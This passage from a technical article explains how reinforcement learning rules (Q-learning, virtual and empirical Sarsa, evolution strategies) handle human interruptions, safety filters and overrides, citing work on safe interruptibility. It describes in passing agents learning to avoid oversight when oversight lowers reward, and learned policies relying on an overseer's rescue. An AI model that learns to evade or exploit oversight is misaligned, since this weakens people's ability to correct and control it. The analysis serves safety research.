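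Orseau and Armstrong note that deleting the interrupted attempts can also bias learning. If people mostly interrupt attempts that are going badly, for example, the remaining data make the policy look better than it is.

The paper also shows that a more complex learner can be safely interruptible. It constructs an idealised agent that learns to act well in any deterministic environment a computer could simulate, though the agent itself could not run on a real computer. This agent can be safely interruptible in the weaker sense that its average shortfall approaches zero over time.

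### Three choices of next action

*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) extends the analysis to many other kinds of override. It starts from the Markov decision process, the standard model of reinforcement learning, which consists of states, actions, rewards, a discount factor and the probabilities of moving between states. It then adds one function, *P*<sub>*A*</sub>(*a* | π, *s*), the probability that action *a* is executed in state *s* when the agent has policy π. In an ordinary decision process, this is the policy's own probability, π(*a* | *s*). In the modified version, it can describe a human takeover, a shield, a worn motor or a supervisor who inspects the whole policy before letting it act.

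They compare three learning rules with the same basic update:

*Q*(*s*, *a*) ← *Q*(*s*, *a*) + α [*r* + γ *Q*(*s*′, *a*′) − *Q*(*s*, *a*)]

Here *a* is the executed action, *r* the reward, *s*′ the next state, γ the discount factor and α the learning rate. The rules differ only in the next action, *a*′:

| Rule | Next action *a*′ | What the values converge to |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | the one with the highest value | the best possible values without overrides |
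| virtual Sarsa | a new draw from the agent's policy | the best possible values without overrides |
| empirical Sarsa | the one executed next, after any override | values that include future overrides, if a stable solution exists |

Virtual Sarsa is essentially the modified version of Sarsa that Orseau and Armstrong proposed. Empirical Sarsa takes future overrides into account but treats the current action as if it will not be overridden.

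All three results assume a table with a separate entry for every state and action, and they again require every action to be executed in every state infinitely often. Random exploration doesn't guarantee this, because an overseer who always blocks an action also blocks random attempts at it. Both versions of Sarsa also need a policy that gradually settles on the action with the highest value.

Empirical Sarsa can fail to settle on a policy. Langlois and Everitt give an example with three actions and a discount factor of 0.9. The first action is worth 2 and the second −2, while the third earns 1 and lets the agent choose again. An overseer replaces the third action with the second, but only if the policy picks the third every time. As long as the policy sometimes picks something else, the third action has the highest value, so training pushes the policy toward always picking it. Once it does,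 the overrides begin and the third action's value drops to 1 − 0.9 × 2 = −0.8, so training then favors the first action.

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) explained the difference between Q-learning and Sarsa by the fact that Sarsa is on-policy, meaning it evaluates the policy that generates the data, while Q-learning is off-policy and can learn about the best policy from another policy's behaviour. This explanation is incomplete, because Virtual Sarsa evaluates the agent's current policy but converges to the same values as Q-learning. Virtual Sarsa ignores the overseer because it draws the next action before any override.

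### One update at the edge of the road

Suppose a car has just moved to the edge of the road and received no reward for that step. From there, recovering is worth 1 and drifting is worth 0. The current policy drifts 80 percent of the time, but the overseer always corrects it. Future rewards are not discounted.

Q-learning uses the best next action, which is to recover, and passes a value of 1 back to the move that brought the car there. Virtual Sarsa draws an action from the policy and passes back 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 on average. Empirical Sarsa uses the executed action, which is always a recovery, so it passes back 1.

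If the earlier move had an estimated value of 0.5 and the learning rate is 0.1, Q-learning and empirical Sarsa both raise the estimate to 0.55, while virtual Sarsa lowers it to 0.47 on average. Their agreement is a coincidence, as becomes clear when the overseer's behaviour changes:

| Overseer | Q-learning | Virtual Sarsa | Empirical Sarsa |
|---|---|---|---|
| corrects every drift | 1 | 0.2 | 1 |
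| corrects half of the drifts | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| absent | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Q-learning arrives at a value of 1 by assuming that the agent will recover by itself. That is too optimistic for the current policy, but Q-learning also values recovering above drifting, which gives the agent a reason to improve. Empirical Sarsa's value of 1 includes the overseer's rescue, so it is accurate for the car and overseer together but becomes wrong as soon as the overseer leaves or grows complacent.

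Virtual Sarsa gives the most accurate estimate of how well the current policy would do without the overseer. This estimate rises from 0.2 to 1 as the policy learns to recover, so it eventually matches Q-learning's.

The example assumes the learner knows that drifting is worth 0. If the overseer has corrected every drift from the start, the learner has never observed the result of an uncorrected one, and its table still holds the initial value for drifting. The true value must come from another source, such as a simulator.

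Designers can also keep empirical Sarsa and change the reward. *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (2017) describes a corrective reward, equal to the value the agent would have obtained without the override minus the value it obtains with it. Each corrected drift is worth 1 after the rescue but would have been worth 0 without it, so the corrective reward is −1. It applies 80 percent of the time and lowers the average from 1 to 0.2, the same as virtual Sarsa. Q-learning needs no such correction. Setting the corrective reward is difficult because, again, someone has to know what drifting would have led to.

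### Proposed or executed action

So far the log has stored executed actions. Consider what happens at the edge of the road if it stores proposals instead. The policy proposes drifting, the overseer steers back, and the car earns 1 point. One log credits that point to recovering and the other to drifting:

| Action in the log | Value of recovering | Value of drifting | Effect once the overseer leaves |
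|---|---|---|---|
| executed | 1 | 0 | the car recovers |
| proposed | 1 | 1 | the car may drift, which is worth 0 |

Storing the proposed action with the outcome of the overseer's rescue makes the overseer part of the environment. In such a log, drifting leads back to the lane as reliably as steering does. None of the three rules can correct this by choosing a different *a*′, because the value of drifting is already wrong.

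This mistake is easy to make because a program that trains an agent normally stores the action the agent chose. Leike and colleagues tested Rainbow, a neural-network version of Q-learning, in a grid where an interruption could stop the agent for the rest of an episode. They had to change their program to learn from the executed action, and Rainbow then ignored the interruptions, as the theory predicts.

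The same mistake probably caused most of the collisions in the multi-robot experiment by Gadipudi and colleagues. Collisions became much rarer with a method that learned only from executed actions.

Storing proposals makes sense if the override will always be there. In *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) studied automatic safety filters that stay on after training, using a simulated pendulum and a simulated quadrotor. Averaged over five learning algorithms, storing the executed action, alone or alongside the proposal, helped when the filter chose the safe action closest to the proposal. It lowered performance when the filter substituted an action that could be unrelated to the proposal, possibly because the agent then learned a lot about actions it would seldom choose. These results concern performance with the filter on, so they don't show what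 to store for an agent that will later work alone.

Krasowski and colleagues also found that training improved when the agent lost reward each time the filter stepped in. Like HACO's penalty for takeovers, this can give recovering a higher value than drifting, even when the log records the agent's proposed actions. But the value of drifting still won't reflect what would happen if the agent were acting on its own.

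A log that stores both actions leaves the choice to a later training run.

### Rewarding whole policies

Some methods learn from a policy's total reward without estimating the value of individual actions. An evolution strategy, for example, tries many slightly different policies and moves toward those that earned more reward. Genetic algorithms work in a similar way.

If an overseer is present during these trials, the totals include the effects of every rescue and interruption. At the edge of the road, a policy that always drifts earns 1 point because the overseer always corrects it. A policy that always recovers also earns 1 point, so the totals don't show that the first policy would earn nothing alone. As Langlois and Everitt point out, direct reward maximisation searches for the policy that earns most under the existing overrides, although a practical search may get stuck before finding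 one.

They show an extreme case of this with a badly faulty control. An agent chooses among three actions that earn 1, 0 and −1, but the control tends to carry out whichever actions the policy gives a low probability. Q-learning and both versions of Sarsa learned to choose the best action every time, so the control usually carried out a different one, and their average reward was −0.46. The evolution strategy learned to give the worst action a probability of about 65 percent and the best one only 2 percent. The control then mostly carried out the best action, and the average reward was 0.55.

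None of the three value-based rules could learn this trick, because they evaluate actions as if the agent could carry them out directly. This was a handicap here, but the first action is the right one to learn if the agent will later work with a repaired control.

### Whisky and gold

Leike and colleagues built a small grid world in which an agent walks to a gold coin worth 50 points and loses 1 point per step. On the way it can drink a flask of whisky worth 5 points, after which 90 percent of its moves are random. The sensible policy is to walk around the flask.

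Langlois and Everitt used a smaller version, four squares wide and two high. Because random moves do less harm in a small space, they biased those moves away from the gold. An agent that has drunk the whisky and tries to step right, toward the gold, succeeds only 19 percent of the time and moves left 36 percent.

Q-learning and virtual Sarsa learned to drink the whisky, while empirical Sarsa and the evolution strategy learned to avoid it. Each method ended with the same choice in every training run.

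Q-learning makes the wrong choice for the same reason that it ignores an overseer. It values the state after the whisky as if the agent could still walk straight to the gold. Ignoring the small discount, drinking would then gain 7 points, 5 for the whisky and 2 for avoiding the detour. The agent's random moves don't correct this estimate, because they are logged as executed actions with accurate results, and those results don't show how rarely the agent can still choose its own moves. Empirical Sarsa uses the moves that actually follow, so the points lost to random moves lower its estimate of the value of drinking.

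A rule that ignores overrides therefore also ignores damage to an agent's control over its actions, which matters for physical machines. For example, a robot arm may be able to lift a box quickly, but doing so overheats a motor and makes later movements unreliable. If the log stores the movements the arm actually made, Q-learning may assign the fast lift a high value because it assumes precise control afterwards. A rule that responds to overrides could learn to protect the motor, but such rules can also learn to avoid oversight when it reduces their reward.

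Designers can avoid the trade-off if they can distinguish an overseer's interventions from other changes to the agent's actions. If the log stored the drunk agent's attempted moves, the staggering would become part of the environment, and Langlois and Everitt expect that Q-learning and virtual Sarsa would then avoid the whisky. The same log could still store executed actions whenever an overseer steps in. For the robot arm, the log would record the operator's movement during a takeover and the policy's own command when a motor slips, so it would need a label showing who was in control. The approach works only if the change depends on what the policy would do in the current state, not on how it would behave in other states.

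### From tables to neural networks

Q-learning can use data from almost any source, including older policies and logs from other systems. But *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that the proof that it finds the best values applies when those values are stored in a table. A neural network has no separate entry for each state and action, so training on one situation can change the values in others, as it did when the Pong agent forgot its penalty.

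Small networks have behaved as the theory predicts. In the original whisky world, Rainbow drank the whisky when it used the Q-learning update and avoided it when Leike and colleagues substituted Sarsa's. Its network had two hidden layers of 100 units each, and the grids were at most ten squares on a side. The researchers trained each agent 20 times and dropped the worst quarter of the runs to reduce noise. This is decent evidence that the choice of next action in the update still matters when the agent uses a network, but it comes from worlds simple enough to write as tables.

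A common change to the update can reverse the result. Many methods add up several recorded rewards before they turn to the estimated value. A three-step version of Q-learning uses the target

*r*<sub>1</sub> + γ*r*<sub>2</sub> + γ²*r*<sub>3</sub> + γ³ max *Q*

where the maximum is over the actions available after the third step. The second and third rewards come from whatever was executed, including random moves and human corrections. Leike and colleagues report that with three steps, the agent quickly learns to avoid the whisky, so they used one step to keep the comparison clean. For a robot under supervision, the same change would let part of a rescue into the value of the mistake before it. The value of −110 in the mug log is the extreme case, because it adds up the recorded outcome all the way to the end.

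There is less theory for policy gradient methods, which are behind much of today's reinforcement learning for language models. They adjust the policy directly, making actions that led to high reward more likely. REINFORCE, the simplest of them, assumes that the policy chose the recorded action, and an override breaks that assumption. On the faulty control, REINFORCE chose the first two actions about equally often and averaged −0.54, worse than any other method. Langlois and Everitt leave a full explanation to future work. Orseau and Armstrong also left open whether methods that search directly for a policy can easily be made safely interruptible.

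The rule for choosing the next action in the learning target is also only one part of a modern training procedure. HACO used the agent's own next action in its targets, much as virtual Sarsa does, but its car still drove toward the road edge when training did not penalize takeovers.

The guarantees also don't cover an overseer who knows something the agent can't observe. In the two-box game, a log of the expert's executed actions gives each box a value of 1, although the true value for an agent that must guess is ½. Q-learning would learn the wrong values even with perfect control labels, because the theory assumes that the state contains everything relevant to the outcome.

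*Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) extends the definition to teams in which people can interrupt each agent independently. Each robot's teammates are part of its environment, so if an operator often stops one robot, the others may learn to work around its absence, even if every log stores executed actions.

These results all describe what training produces. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) stress that a reinforcement learning process adapts when the effects of its actions change, whereas the finished policy generally does not. They also redrew a causal diagram used by Langlois and Everitt because it could suggest that the policy observes the override before acting, when in the model the policy sees only the current state. A frozen policy that learned to rely on rescue will therefore keep doing so after the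 overseer leaves, unless someone retrains it under the new conditions.
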